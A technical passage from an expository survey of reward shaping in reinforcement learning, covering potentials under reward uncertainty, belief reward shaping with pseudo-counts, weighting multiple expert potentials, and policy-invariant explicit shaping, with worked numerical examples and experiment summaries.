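| Weed | 2,845 | 420 | 662.5 | 600 |
| Bush | 3,000 | 394 | 654.6 | 637 |

The potential is too high at both the weed and the bush, because each V\* is the return of a caterpillar that already knows the truth. It also wrongly ranks the weed above the bush. A caterpillar that looks one step ahead gets a shaped reward of −12.1 for eating at the weed and −45.6 for crawling to the bush, so it stays at the weed.

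With this potential, the planner sends the caterpillar to the bush if it looks at least six steps ahead. Without a potential it needs eight steps, and with the Bayes-optimal value as the potential it needs only one. The sampled-value potential therefore helps a little here, but it can't replace a search that takes learning into account. After the caterpillar first tries the bush, only one hypothesis remains and the potential becomes exact.

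Another candidate is the optimal value under the posterior-mean reward, which is 420 at the weed. This is too low because it leaves out the value of anything the caterpillar learns about the reward. When the transitions are known, the Bayes-optimal value lies between these two estimates, because learning never has negative value and is never worth more than being told the true reward at the start.

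A small sample can also miss unlikely worlds. If the agent draws ten worlds from the caterpillar's prior, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them has food in the bush. The potential is then computed as if the bush were bare. If the caterpillar does find food there, that event has zero probability in every sampled world, so all the weights become zero and the agent has to draw new samples.

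### A potential learned from many tasks

An agent may have no explicit prior but plenty of experience with related tasks. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, train a neural network to supply a potential for new tasks from the same distribution. The tasks may differ in their rewards, transitions and even actions, as long as they share the same state space. The ideal network would minimise

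E_i [Φ(s) − V\*ᵢ(s)]²

where i is a task drawn from the distribution. A squared error is smallest at the mean, so at each state this Φ equals the average optimal value over the tasks. It is the sampled-value potential with prior weights, before any evidence about the present task. The network stores only this one function, with no measure of how much the tasks disagree. As V\*ᵢ isn't available, Zou and colleagues update a copy of the network by one step of Q-learning on each task, and train the original to predict the results.

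On a new task, the designer can keep the potential fixed, in which case the 1999 theorem applies to any learner. Or the network can continue to learn. One of its outputs, V, then serves as the potential, while another, A, estimates how much worse each action is than the best one. The learning error for A is

R + γV(s′) − V(s) + γ maxₐ′ A(s′,a′) − A(s,a)

This is the ordinary Q-learning error for Q = V + A. The potential changes constantly, but each update uses the current V in both places, so the agent is still learning the true values.

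One test used CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with pole lengths between 0.25 and 5. With shaping, the median return on 40 new lengths reached its maximum of 200 after 4 updates, compared with 8 when the same network adapted without shaping using MAML, a standard meta-learning method. A fixed potential learned on carts with two possible pushes also sped up learning on carts that accept a push of any strength. In a second test on grids with randomly placed goals and obstacles, the potential again sped up learning.

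Neither test involved an unknown reward. The pole's length affected the dynamics but not the reward. In the grids, the goal's location was part of the state, so the network received it as input.

A fixed average potential is less useful when the goal is hidden. In a corridor of eleven cells with a box at each end, one box holds a prize worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the average potential is 6.7 at either end and 5.9 in the middle, so it draws the agent to one end or the other. If the agent opens the left box and finds it empty, the fixed potential still falls from 6.7 to 5.9 as the agent walks back to the middle, which discourages the correct move. A potential weighted by the posterior instead rises from 3.5 to 5.9 along the same path, so it guides the agent toward the other box. Both potentials preserve the optimal policy.

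### Rewards that depend on a hidden stage

The unknown fact in these examples never changes. In other tasks the agent's own actions change it, as when a robot must fetch coffee before going to an office but isn't sure whether it has the coffee yet. The general model is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives only clues about the state and keeps a belief over the possibilities. A BAMDP is a special case in which the hidden part is the unknown environment. Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko introduced potentials on such beliefs in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (2013). According to Kim and colleagues, they based the potentials on domain knowledge and found that planning became more efficient.

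Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, applied the idea to reward machines with noisy signals. The potential is the average over the stages described earlier, weighted by the agent's belief, and stage u has the potential

Φ(u) = |U| − d(u)

|U| is the number of stages, and d(u) is the smallest number of transitions from u to success. In the coffee task, which has four stages, "start" and "has coffee" both have a potential of 3, "done" has 4, and "failed" has a very low value. Suppose the agent is certain it is at the start, and a signal then leads it to assign equal probability to "has coffee" and "done". Its expected potential rises from 3 to 3.5, so the shaping reward at γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15.

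The start has the same potential as "has coffee" because the machine includes a shortcut for finding coffee and office in the same cell. With the shortcut, fetching the coffee gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as standing still. Without it, the start would have a potential of 2, and the agent would receive 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 for definitely fetching the coffee.

The sensors usually leave the agent with some doubt. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, a later version of the work, gives an example with coffee in 2 of 108 cells and a sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. One detection raises the probability of coffee only to 65%, because the 106 cells without coffee produce many false alarms. If the agent stays in place for two more steps and gets the same signal, its belief rises to 96% even though it has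 learned nothing new, because the update treats each signal as independent evidence.

This mistake doesn't break the shaping guarantee, because even a badly computed belief is a function of the history, so its potential still cancels over time. But the mistake can distort the reward itself, which the method also computes from the belief. The agent earns the increase in its belief that it has succeeded, minus any increase in its belief that it has failed. Suppose an agent is certain that it has the coffee, and an office detection is correct 80% of the time. A false detection then earns it 0.8. It also ends the episode, because the program stops once the belief in success or failure reaches one half. Shaping preserves the best policy for this belief-based reward, which may not be the best policy for delivering coffee.

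In a test with three noisy sensors, a correct hand-written machine did worse than one learned from data. With the correct machine, the belief in success could build up during an episode and end the episode too early. The learned machine slowed this build-up.

Both versions of the method learn the reward machine and the policy together. They restart the policy when they adopt a new machine, so the old machine's potential cannot distort the new policy. Parać and colleagues found that shaping reduced the number of training episodes and improved the final policy on the coffee task with three noisy sensors, and that it helped more as the noise increased. They suggest that shaping also exposes wrong machines sooner, because it encourages the agent to act on them, which produces evidence against them.

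The later version uses a neural network for the policy instead of a table. On the coffee task, shaping again sped up learning, but final performance was similar with and without it, and the benefit hardly varied with the noise. The paper attributes the difference to collecting more experience before learning the first machine, so that shaping was less needed to reveal that machine's errors.

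## A prior on rewards that fades with experience

A potential rewards an agent only for changing its position or its beliefs. A designer may want to reward something else, such as attempting a difficult jump, whether or not the attempt succeeds. *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom and Rosman, 2018) allows any such reward by including it in a prior. The agent observes the true reward after each action, but it learns from an estimate that combines these observations with the prior. As observations accumulate, the estimate approaches the true reward and the prior's influence fades.

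### From observed reward to belief reward

For each transition τ = (s, a, s′), the designer chooses a set of hypotheses about how its reward is distributed, and gives each a prior probability. When the agent makes the transition and observes a reward r, the program does four things:

1. It updates the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability by p(r|h) and rescaling.
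2. It picks the most probable hypothesis.
3. It computes the mean reward under that hypothesis, which Marom and Rosman call the belief reward, μ̂.
4. It updates the Q-value with μ̂ in place of r, where α is the step size:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[μ̂ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The shaping reward is thus μ̂ − r. The belief reward can differ from the posterior-mean reward. In the first lever example, where the counts ended at 4 and 2, the posterior mean is 2/3, but the most probable payout rate is 3/4.

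The learner is otherwise ordinary Q-learning. It doesn't plan around its uncertainty or assign value to gathering information, so the method is meant to reach the true MDP's optimal policy in the long run, not to learn Bayes-optimally.

### The pseudo-count

In many tasks the reward for a transition is a fixed number μ. To get a formula for this case, Marom and Rosman first pretend that the reward has normally distributed noise with variance σ², and give its mean a normal prior with mean μ₀ and variance σ²/λ. The posterior mean weights each piece of evidence by one over its variance. The prior therefore has weight λ/σ² and each of the n observations has weight 1/σ², which gives

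μ̂ = [(λ/σ²)μ₀ + (n/σ²)μ] / [(λ + n)/σ²] = (λμ₀ + nμ)/(λ + n)

The noise cancels, so the formula still holds as σ shrinks to zero. The parameter λ is the pseudo-count, and the shaping that remains after n visits is

μ̂ − μ = (μ₀ − μ) × λ/(λ + n)

Half of the prior's effect remains after λ visits and a tenth after 9λ. The table shows the belief reward for a step whose true reward is −1.

| Visits | μ₀ = 1, λ = 100 | μ₀ = 1, λ = 1,000 | μ₀ = 100, λ = 10,000 |
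|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.82 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | −0.82 | 0 | 90.8 |
| 10,000 | −0.98 | −0.82 | 49.5 |
| 100,000 | −1.00 | −0.98 | 8.2 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

The estimated reward changes sign when nμ cancels λμ₀. If μ = −1, this takes 1,000 visits with a prior mean of μ₀ = 1 and λ = 1,000, and a million visits with μ₀ = 100 and λ = 10,000.

The prior is a way of giving advice, and λ sets how long the advice lasts rather than measuring actual uncertainty about the reward. Someone who knows that a reward is fixed, but not what it is, learns it from a single observation. The formula updates the estimate more slowly only because the prior's variance, σ²/λ, shrinks along with the noise. In their experiments, Marom and Rosman also set positive prior means for steps that they knew had a reward of −1.

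In the two-state task from the beginning, a permanent bonus for entering B was harmless only below about 2.1. If the designer instead sets the prior mean for entering B to 5, where the true reward is 0, the belief reward is 5λ/(λ + n), which falls below 2.1 after about 1.4λ entries. With λ = 1,000, shuttling between A and B looks best to the agent for roughly the first 1,400 entries. Each lap adds to the count n, which lowers the belief reward until the agent stops shuttling.

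### What the theorem requires

Marom and Rosman prove that Q-learning with belief rewards is consistent with the optimal policy of the original MDP. The theorem has these conditions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and its rewards have finite variance. If γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach the end of the task.
- The usual conditions for Q-learning hold. For every state-action pair, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, so the agent has to keep trying every action in every state.
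- The rewards for each transition are independent draws from a distribution that never changes.
- The hypotheses for each transition include its true reward distribution.
- The most probable hypothesis converges to the true one. Among other things, this requires the likelihood to vary continuously across the hypotheses and the true one not to lie on the edge of the set.

The designer may shape only some transitions and leave the rest to ordinary Q-learning.

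The proof is that after enough visits, the chosen hypothesis is within ε of the true distribution, and the remaining step sizes still satisfy the Q-learning conditions. From then on, the agent is running Q-learning with almost correct rewards. Three points in this argument need more care.

### The bias must shrink to zero

If the rewards are only almost correct, so are the values, because an error of ε in every reward can again add up to ε/(1 − γ). Ramaswamy, Bhatnagar and Quevedo (2018), in *Asynchronous stochastic approximations with asymptotically biased errors and deep multi-agent learning*, find that in related schemes, including approximate value iteration, bounded errors don't make the estimates unstable but do affect where they end up. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly assumes that the biased part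 of the noise vanishes relative to the size of the estimates.

Belief rewards can meet this requirement, because the final error in the Q-values is at most ε/(1 − γ) for every positive ε and so must be zero. This argument requires γ below 1, since the bound is infinite at γ = 1. In that case, the proof has to rely instead on the assumption that every policy finishes.

The Q-values also lag behind the belief rewards. If the step size is 1/n on the nth pull, which satisfies the conditions, the Q-value of a lever in a one-step task is the average of all its past belief rewards. With a true reward of −1, a prior mean of 1 and λ = 1,000, the belief reward reaches zero after 1,000 pulls, but the Q-value takes about 2,500. A constant step size reduces the weight of old rewards faster, but it violates the condition on the squared step sizes.

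### Every relevant transition must keep being visited

Each transition has its own count n, which grows only when the agent makes that transition. This makes pessimistic priors more dangerous than optimistic ones. Suppose an agent chooses between a lever with a known reward of 1 and a second lever with λ = 1,000. It picks at random 10% of the time, and its Q-values follow the belief rewards closely.

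If the second lever's reward is 0 and its prior mean is 4, it looks better than the first for 3,000 pulls. The agent pulls it 95% of the time, so the mistake lasts about 3,200 steps. If the reward is 2 and the prior mean is −2, the lever looks worse than the first for 3,000 pulls. The agent then pulls it only 5% of the time, so the mistake lasts about 60,000 steps. Without random choices, the agent would never pull the lever and so would never correct the mistake.

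Ma and Lee (2025) prove a result of this kind in *EUBRL* for their own Bayesian learner, which explores where its posterior is uncertain. They construct a two-lever task in which the prior is wrong but has little uncertainty. The learner therefore explores little, and with high probability it makes an unbounded number of clearly suboptimal choices. Belief reward shaping avoids this only if something other than the posterior, such as random actions, keeps the agent exploring.

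### Convergence of distributions is not convergence of means

The proof shows that the estimated distribution of the reward converges to the true one. But Q-learning uses the mean of the estimated distribution, which can fail to converge to the true mean when very large rewards are very rare. For example, let each hypothesis be a number θ between −1/2 and 1/2. If θ isn't zero, the reward is 1/θ² with probability θ² and otherwise 0, so its mean is 1 however small θ is. If θ = 0, the reward is always 0.

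Suppose θ = 0 is true, and the prior leans slightly towards positive values, with a density proportional to 1 + θ. After n rewards of 0, the most probable hypothesis is θ = 1/(2n + 1). This estimate converges to the true value, and the reward distribution it describes converges to the true distribution. After 100 zeros, for example, the most probable hypothesis is a jackpot of 40,401 with a probability of one in 40,401. But the belief reward is exactly 1 after any number of zeros, so an agent that could get a sure reward of 0.5 elsewhere would wrongly pass it up forever.

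In this simple version, the likelihood jumps at the jackpot values. Adding a little normally distributed noise to every reward makes the likelihood continuous, as the theorem requires, but the problem remains. The means do converge if the designer uses only hypotheses whose rewards lie within one fixed range. The normal model with known variance also avoids the problem, because its mean is the parameter that the program estimates.

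### When the hypotheses leave out the truth

Marom and Rosman write that the guarantee is lost if the true distribution is missing from the set. The most probable hypothesis still converges to the closest one available, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average amount by which the true distribution's log-probability of the data exceeds the hypothesis's.

For some families that is enough. Take normal distributions with a fixed variance σ² and an unknown mean m. Apart from terms that don't depend on m, the divergence from the true distribution is

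E[(r − m)²] / 2σ²

and this is smallest when m is the true mean. One can also see it from the estimate itself, which is (λμ₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ)/(λ + n). By the law of large numbers it tends to the true mean, whatever the shape of the true distribution. A lever that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise looks nothing like a bell curve, but the belief reward converges to 0.9. Since optimal policies depend on rewards only through their means, the learner loses nothing in the end.

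Ma and Lee's results rely on the same fact. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, which no normal distribution does, yet they prove near-optimal learning rates for a normal prior on the mean reward. Their analysis of suitable priors separates the error of the estimate into a bias from the prior and ordinary sampling error. For the formula above, with r̄ as the average observed reward, the split is

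μ̂ − μ = (μ₀ − μ) × λ/(λ + n) + (r̄ − μ) × n/(λ + n)

In the long run, the bias shrinks like 1/n and the sampling error like 1/√n, so the sampling error eventually exceeds the bias. A prior strong enough to serve as shaping greatly delays this. If the prior mean is off by 2, λ is 1,000 and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the bias stays larger than the typical sampling error for four million visits.

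Other families converge to the wrong mean. The Laplace distribution has a sharp central peak and heavier tails than the normal, and a designer might choose it so that outliers have less influence. If its width is fixed, the closest Laplace distribution is centred on the median of the true rewards. If a lever gives 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, the median is 0 but the mean is 2. As data accumulates, the belief reward tends to 0, so an agent choosing between this lever and a sure reward of 1 settles on the sure reward with growing confidence, losing 1 per choice on average.

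A set of normal distributions also fails if its means cover too small a range. If the designer allows only means between 0 and 1 and the true mean is 2, the belief reward rises no higher than 1.

### The cliff jump

Marom and Rosman's first experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with a cleft between the start and the goal. The agent can cross only by jumping from the edge. A jump succeeds with probability 0.2, and a failed one sends the agent back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Training ran for 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

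The priors encouraged moving towards a particular square on the edge, jumping from it, and, once across, moving towards the goal. These transitions had a prior mean of μ₀, and moves that brought the agent no closer had −μ₀. The experimenters grouped transitions into five "belief clusters" instead of giving each transition its own prior. Transitions in the same cluster share one prior and pool their observations.

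With the best of 25 settings, belief reward shaping reached the optimal policy almost immediately. Potential-based shaping took about 50 episodes, whether or not the potentials depended on the action, and plain Q-learning took about 700. Marom and Rosman attribute belief reward shaping's speed to rewarding particular transitions directly. The result shows how the method performs when well tuned.

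Performance depended on the pseudo-count λ. With μ₀ = 1, even λ = 100 improved on Q-learning. With λ = 1,000, the agents learned roughly as fast as with the best settings, but their performance dropped between episodes 150 and 200. By then the bonus for jumping had faded, and the agents learned that most jumps fail and explored before returning to the right route.

With μ₀ = 100 and λ = 10,000, the agents found the optimal policy immediately but lost it at around episode 500, when they began stepping in and out of the edge square repeatedly to collect the bonus. The bonus would change sign only after a million visits, and the whole run had at most 100,000 steps, so it was too short for the eventual guarantee to help.

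The formula may explain why the trouble came so late. Stepping towards the edge square had a prior mean of +100 and stepping away had −100, so at γ = 1 the prior rewards over a lap sum to zero, as they would with a potential. But the two clusters have separate counts, so their rewards can fade unevenly, which can make a harmless set of shaping rewards harmful. If the agent has made 3,000 moves of the rewarded kind and 4,000 of the penalised kind, the bonus has faded to 76.7 and the penalty to −71.7, and each lap earns 5.

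In another test, the experimenters kept only the two clusters for approaching the edge, with μ₀ = 1 and λ = 10,000. The agents did worse than with no shaping, again because they paced in and out of the edge square. At first, the rewards for a lap add up to 1 − 1 = 0, while each step beyond the cleft has a reward of −1, so an agent that hasn't yet found the goal has little reason to cross. Rewarding only the jump clearly improved on Q-learning.

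The experiment doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The step size was a constant 0.05, and γ was 1 although some policies never reach the goal. *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) finds that a constant step size α can leave a lasting bias of order √α in Q-learning when several actions tie for best, as they often do on a grid. The guarantee for clusters also requires all transitions in a cluster to have the same true reward distribution, but the cluster for approaching the goal, as defined, includes the final move, which gives 100 instead of −1. If the program pooled those rewards, a direct walk of 15 steps from the far edge would average 5.7 per step, and the belief reward for approaching the goal would stay positive forever. Applying the fixed-reward formula to each move's own reward would avoid this.

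### Backgammon

The second experiment used the first version of TD-Gammon, a neural network from the 1990s that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Marom and Rosman trained a baseline network on 50,000 games. They then trained new networks for the same number of games and tested them against the baseline every 500 games.

One network had simple priors that favoured beginner's principles, such as leaving no piece exposed, with prior means of ±0.5 and λ = 3,000. Another had more detailed priors that took account of the position. For comparison, two other networks received the same rewards as permanent bonuses.

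| Network | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Simple priors | After 10,000 games, as good as an unshaped network after 17,000; about equal to the baseline at the end |
| Detailed priors | Almost 45% of points after 10,000 games, which took an unshaped network 24,000; 60% at the end |
| Simple permanent bonuses | Better than the simple priors at first, but never above 35% |
| Detailed permanent bonuses | Never reached 50% |

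This is the clearest evidence that fading matters, because each pair of networks differed only in whether the bonuses faded. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, but Marom and Rosman expect the shaped and unshaped networks to reach the same policy eventually, since their rewards become almost identical. The final score of 60% suggests that the networks hadn't by the end of training. The experimenters left potentials out of this test because there were too many ways to build them for a fair comparison.

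### Fading priors compared with potentials

The advantage of a belief reward over a potential is clearest at the cliff edge, where a belief reward can reward the attempt to jump. A potential on squares rewards a successful jump and penalises a failed one, so an agent that jumps is penalised four times out of five. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* also lets the extra reward depend on the action. Its proof likewise concerns only the policy the learner converges to, and it assumes that the learner never settles on certain policies.

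In return, the designer gives up any guarantee for the period before the prior has faded, whereas potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy from the first step. The earlier test, which compares 2ε/(1 − γ) with the smallest gap in value between an optimal and a suboptimal action, can be applied to belief rewards by setting ε to the largest remaining shaping reward. If that gap is 1, γ is 0.9, the prior means are off by 2 and λ is 1,000, each shaped transition needs 39,000 visits to pass the test. That is far more than the 1,000 visits at which the sign changes, although the test is conservative.

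Potentials can still work badly in practice. In the cliff-jump test, agents given one badly scaled potential performed as poorly after 1,000 episodes as they had at the start.

A designer can also make a bonus fade on a fixed schedule. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reduces its shaping to exactly zero by a set training epoch, after which every policy's shaped return equals its true return. The paper notes that this doesn't undo the effects of earlier training. Unlike a pseudo-count, a schedule ends the bonus at a known time, even for transitions that the agent has stopped making. But it may withdraw advice before the agent has had a chance to act on it.

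Like changing potentials, belief rewards in a replay buffer go out of date, and the program can recompute them from the stored true rewards. *Reward Inflation* (2026) has a similar problem because it multiplies rewards by a factor that grows during training, so its buffer holds rewards on different scales. Its analysis proves that a simple Q-learner converges if the factor stops growing, but needs extra conditions otherwise.

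Bahrpeyma counts 21 methods that add an adaptive shaping reward to the true one, and belief reward shaping is the only one with a guarantee that becomes exact in the limit. The survey also describes a 2025 method called self-adaptive shaping, which bases its bonus on estimated success rates drawn from Beta distributions, so the bonuses vary widely at first and settle as data come in. The support for this method is empirical, and no theorem shows that it preserves the optimal policy.

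## Learning how far to trust shaping advice

A pseudo-count fixes in advance how long a piece of advice will influence the agent, whether or not the advice is good. An agent that observes the true reward can learn how good the advice is. An adviser who rates a state at 8 is in effect predicting the return from that state, and the agent can compare that prediction with the returns it gets.

*Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2018) builds a method on this idea. The agent has N experts, each a potential function. They may come from human guesses, demonstrations or value functions learned on earlier tasks, and some may be badly wrong. The agent uses their weighted average as its potential and changes the weights as returns come in.

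### A distribution over the weights

The weights w₁, …, w_N are never negative and add up to 1. As the agent doesn't know the right weights, it keeps a Dirichlet distribution over them, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two options. Each expert has a count αᵢ, and its average weight is its share of all the counts. The combined potential is

Φ̂(s) = Σ αᵢΦᵢ(s) / Σ αᵢ

To learn from a return d observed from state s, the agent assumes that expert i is the right one with probability wᵢ, and that the return is then normally distributed around Φᵢ(s). The evidence eᵢ for expert i is the density of that normal distribution at d. Its variance σ̂² is simply the variance of all the returns so far. Bayes' rule gives

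new density of w ∝ (Σ eᵢwᵢ) × old density of w

Gimelfarb and colleagues call this Bayesian model combination. The more common method, Bayesian model averaging, assumes that a single expert is right throughout and eventually gives that expert all the weight. Model combination can also converge to a mixture of experts.

The exact posterior soon becomes unmanageable. A single return turns one Dirichlet distribution into a mixture of N, and every later return adds more. With five experts and 1,000 returns, there would be about 42 billion components. The agent therefore replaces the posterior after each return with a single Dirichlet distribution that has the same average weights. It also matches the average of one squared weight, which determines the total count. If m₁ is the average of w₁ and s₁ the average of w₁², then

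α₀ = (m₁ − s₁)/(s₁ − m₁²) and αᵢ = mᵢα₀

where α₀ is the new total. The cost of an update grows only in proportion to the number of experts.

### One update with two experts

Suppose the agent starts with counts of 1 and 1. Expert 1 rates a state at 8 and expert 2 rates it at 4. The standard deviation of returns is 2, and the agent observes a return of 7.

1. Expert 1 is off by 1 and expert 2 by 3, so the evidence favours expert 1 by exp[(3² − 1²)/(2 × 2²)] = 2.72 to 1.
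2. The exact posterior is a mixture. With probability 0.73 expert 1 gets the credit and the counts become (2, 1), and with probability 0.27 they become (1, 2).
3. Over this mixture, w₁ averages 0.5770 and w₁² averages 0.4104.
4. The new total is (0.5770 − 0.4104)/(0.4104 − 0.3330) = 2.15, which gives counts of 1.24 and 0.91.

The combined potential of the state rises from 6 to 6.31. The total count rises by only 0.15, because the return leaves a lot of doubt about which expert deserves the credit. A return that clearly favoured one expert would raise it by 1, and a return of 6, halfway between the two ratings, would change nothing. After ten returns of 7, the exact posterior gives expert 1 an average weight of 0.87, whereas model averaging would give it 0.99995.

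### What the returns reveal about an expert

According to Gimelfarb and colleagues, model combination converges towards the best ensemble of experts. But the model assumes that each return comes from one expert or another, not from their average. Suppose the agent learns only from the state above and every return is 7. Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 would make the combined potential exactly right, but each return increases expert 1's weight, so the potential approaches 8.

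The evidence for an expert also depends on the level of its potential, although the potential guides the agent mainly through differences between states. Take two states that are really worth 2 and 6. One expert rates them at 12 and 16, which is too high but gets the difference right. Another rates both at 4, which gives no guidance. With a standard deviation of 2, each return favours the uninformative expert by about 160,000 to 1. The level does have some effect on learning, since it acts like an optimistic or pessimistic starting guess. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that shifting a potential by a constant can measurably improve deep reinforcement learning. But an expert with the right differences shouldn't be penalised this heavily, and the designer could help by letting the agent learn an offset for each expert.

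The returns can also be misleading, because they come from the agent's current policy, while the ideal potential is V\*. Suppose the state is worth 8 to an optimal agent, but the agent gets only 4 from it early in training. Each early return then favours expert 2 by 7.4 to 1. After fifty of these, the agent needs fifty returns of 8 to make the two weights equal again, because the update counts old returns as much as new ones.

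Finally, the agent must keep shaping rewards out of the evidence, as in a BAMDP. Gimelfarb and colleagues' algorithm trains on the sum of true and shaping rewards, and they don't specify whether it removes the shaping rewards before computing the evidence. If it doesn't, it would treat a true return of 7 with a combined potential of 6 as a return of 1, which favours expert 2 by about 150 to 1.

### Whether changing weights are safe

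All these errors only slow learning, as long as the shaping stays potential-based. Gimelfarb and colleagues claim that it does, because a weighted average of potentials is itself a potential. This is clearly true when the weights are fixed.

Their main algorithm changes the weights only between episodes, so each episode has one fixed potential. This is safe if the potential is zero at the end of the episode, but the published algorithm doesn't set it to zero. That omission could matter in their grid test, where γ is 1 and a leftover potential doesn't shrink with time.

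If the agent updates the weights after every step, the condition on time-varying potentials applies, as Gimelfarb and colleagues acknowledge. With w for the weights when the agent arrived in s and w′ for those when it arrives in s′, the shaping reward must be

γ Σ w′ᵢΦᵢ(s′) − Σ wᵢΦᵢ(s)

A program breaks this rule if it computes each expert's shaping reward and then multiplies it by the latest weight. Bahrpeyma makes the same point about a single potential whose weight follows a schedule. When the rule is broken, the agent can gain more on entering a state than it loses on leaving it, as with a changing divisor in reward normalisation. An agent whose behaviour makes the weights swing back and forth could keep collecting such gains until the weights settle.

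As with the count of levers tried, shaping can still change how learners rank over a lifetime even if the potential is set to zero after each episode. If expert 1 rates the starting state at 8 and expert 2 rates it at 4, a learner that makes expert 2 look right can raise its total shaped reward by up to 4 per episode. An ordinary learner doesn't plan ahead to exploit this, but an outer algorithm that selects learners by their total shaped reward might.

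### Tests with good and bad experts

Gimelfarb and colleagues tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent must collect flags in the right order. Each move costs 1 and each invalid move costs 1 more. The five experts were:

- the optimal value function V\*;
- a rough estimate that assumes the flags are equally far apart;
- a potential of zero everywhere;
- random numbers between −20 and 20;
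- −V\*, which is wrong about everything.

The experiments ran Q-learning and the related algorithm Sarsa 100 times each, and DQN 20 times. All three came to put most of their weight on V\* and learned almost as fast as with V\* alone. The rough estimate helped the tabular learners about as much as V\* did, but V\* was considerably better for DQN, which uses a neural network, even though the two potentials have similar values.

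The second task was CartPole, with a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, a limit of 500 steps and γ = 0.95. The five experts were the formula 20 × (1 − |angle|/0.2618), a small pre-trained neural network, the network's output with its sign reversed, random numbers, and zero. Gimelfarb and colleagues judged the formula a better guide than the network, whose estimates were biased and noisy, and they report that the learned weights were sensitive to such errors. The formula also has the right scale, since balancing the pole forever would earn a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

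The grid test shows that the method can pick out an excellent expert from poor ones. It is less informative about the usual situation, in which every expert is partly wrong. The agent also gives each expert the same weight in every state. If one expert is right in the west of a map and another in the east, weighting them equally leaves the potential half wrong everywhere. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest separate weights for different states as future work, though this would need more memory.

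### Advice that isn't a potential

Many people find it easier to say which actions are good than to rate states. The method mentioned earlier, which Harutyunyan and co-authors proposed in 2015, turns any such advice into an action-dependent potential. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains why the method fails.

The agent learns a second value function Φ(s,a), using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies Φ(s,a) = −advice + γΦ(s′,a′) on average. Rearranging gives

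γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = advice

The shaping reward therefore has the form of a potential difference but equals the original advice. Harutyunyan and co-authors argued that the shaped values differ from the true ones only by the initial potential Φ₀, so if Φ₀ is zero, the agent could choose the action with the highest shaped value.

Behboudian and colleagues found that this holds only for the first state and action the agent visits. After that, the difference is the current potential, which depends on the action. Once Φ has converged, the agent maximises the true reward plus the advice, as if the advice were a plain bonus.

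Suppose that in the two-state task from the beginning, the advice is 5 for entering B and the agent shuttles between A and B. Then Φ converges to −26.3 for moving from A to B and to −23.7 for turning back at B. The shaping reward for entering B is 0.9 × (−23.7) + 26.3 = 5, the same bonus that caused the problem before. At B, turning back has a shaped value of 23.7 and finishing has 10, so the agent never finishes.

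Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the failure on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.3. The adviser gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. From a cell next to the goal, going back and forth earns 1/(1 − 0.3²) = 1.10 in advice, slightly more than the reward for reaching the goal. Over 50 runs the method did not converge to the optimal policy, and raising the initial rate of random actions from 10% to 30% or 50% didn't help. The 2015 tests had used only good advice, so they couldn't have revealed the problem.

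The direct fix is to add the current potential back before comparing actions. At B the values become 10 for finishing and 23.7 − 23.7 = 0 for turning back, so the agent finishes. In the 2 × 2 grid, an agent with this fix found the optimal policy despite the bad advice. But with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

This happens because Φ keeps changing while the agent learns. Suppose a recommended action had a potential of −1 when the agent last updated its value, so its shaped value is about 1 too high. If the potential has since fallen to −3, adding it back as a correction undervalues the action by about 2. Good advice keeps pushing the potential down, so the correction discourages the actions that the adviser recommends.

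Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the true reward alone and learns Φ separately. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After about C episodes the agent is an ordinary learner again, so it converges to the optimal policy under the usual conditions, which include continued exploration. PIES found the optimal policy with the bad adviser. It also learned faster than plain Sarsa with good advice, both on a 20 × 20 grid and in CartPole.

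These results depended on how fast the advice faded. The experimenters used C = 5 for bad advice and C = 50 for good advice in the 2 × 2 grid, C = 100 on the larger grid, and C = 200 in CartPole. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way, and PIES has no way to learn it.

### Success rates as advice

An agent can also derive advice from its own past episodes, as in the self-adaptive shaping mentioned earlier. Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, reward a state according to how often the episodes that passed through it succeeded. If a state appeared N_S times in successful episodes and N_F times in failed ones, the program draws a success rate from a Beta(N_S + 1, N_F + 1) distribution. It rescales this number, multiplies it by a weight λ and adds it to the true reward.

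| Record of the state | Mean of the sampled rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Never visited | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 failures | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 successes, 7 failures | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 300 successes, 700 failures | 0.30 | 0.01 |

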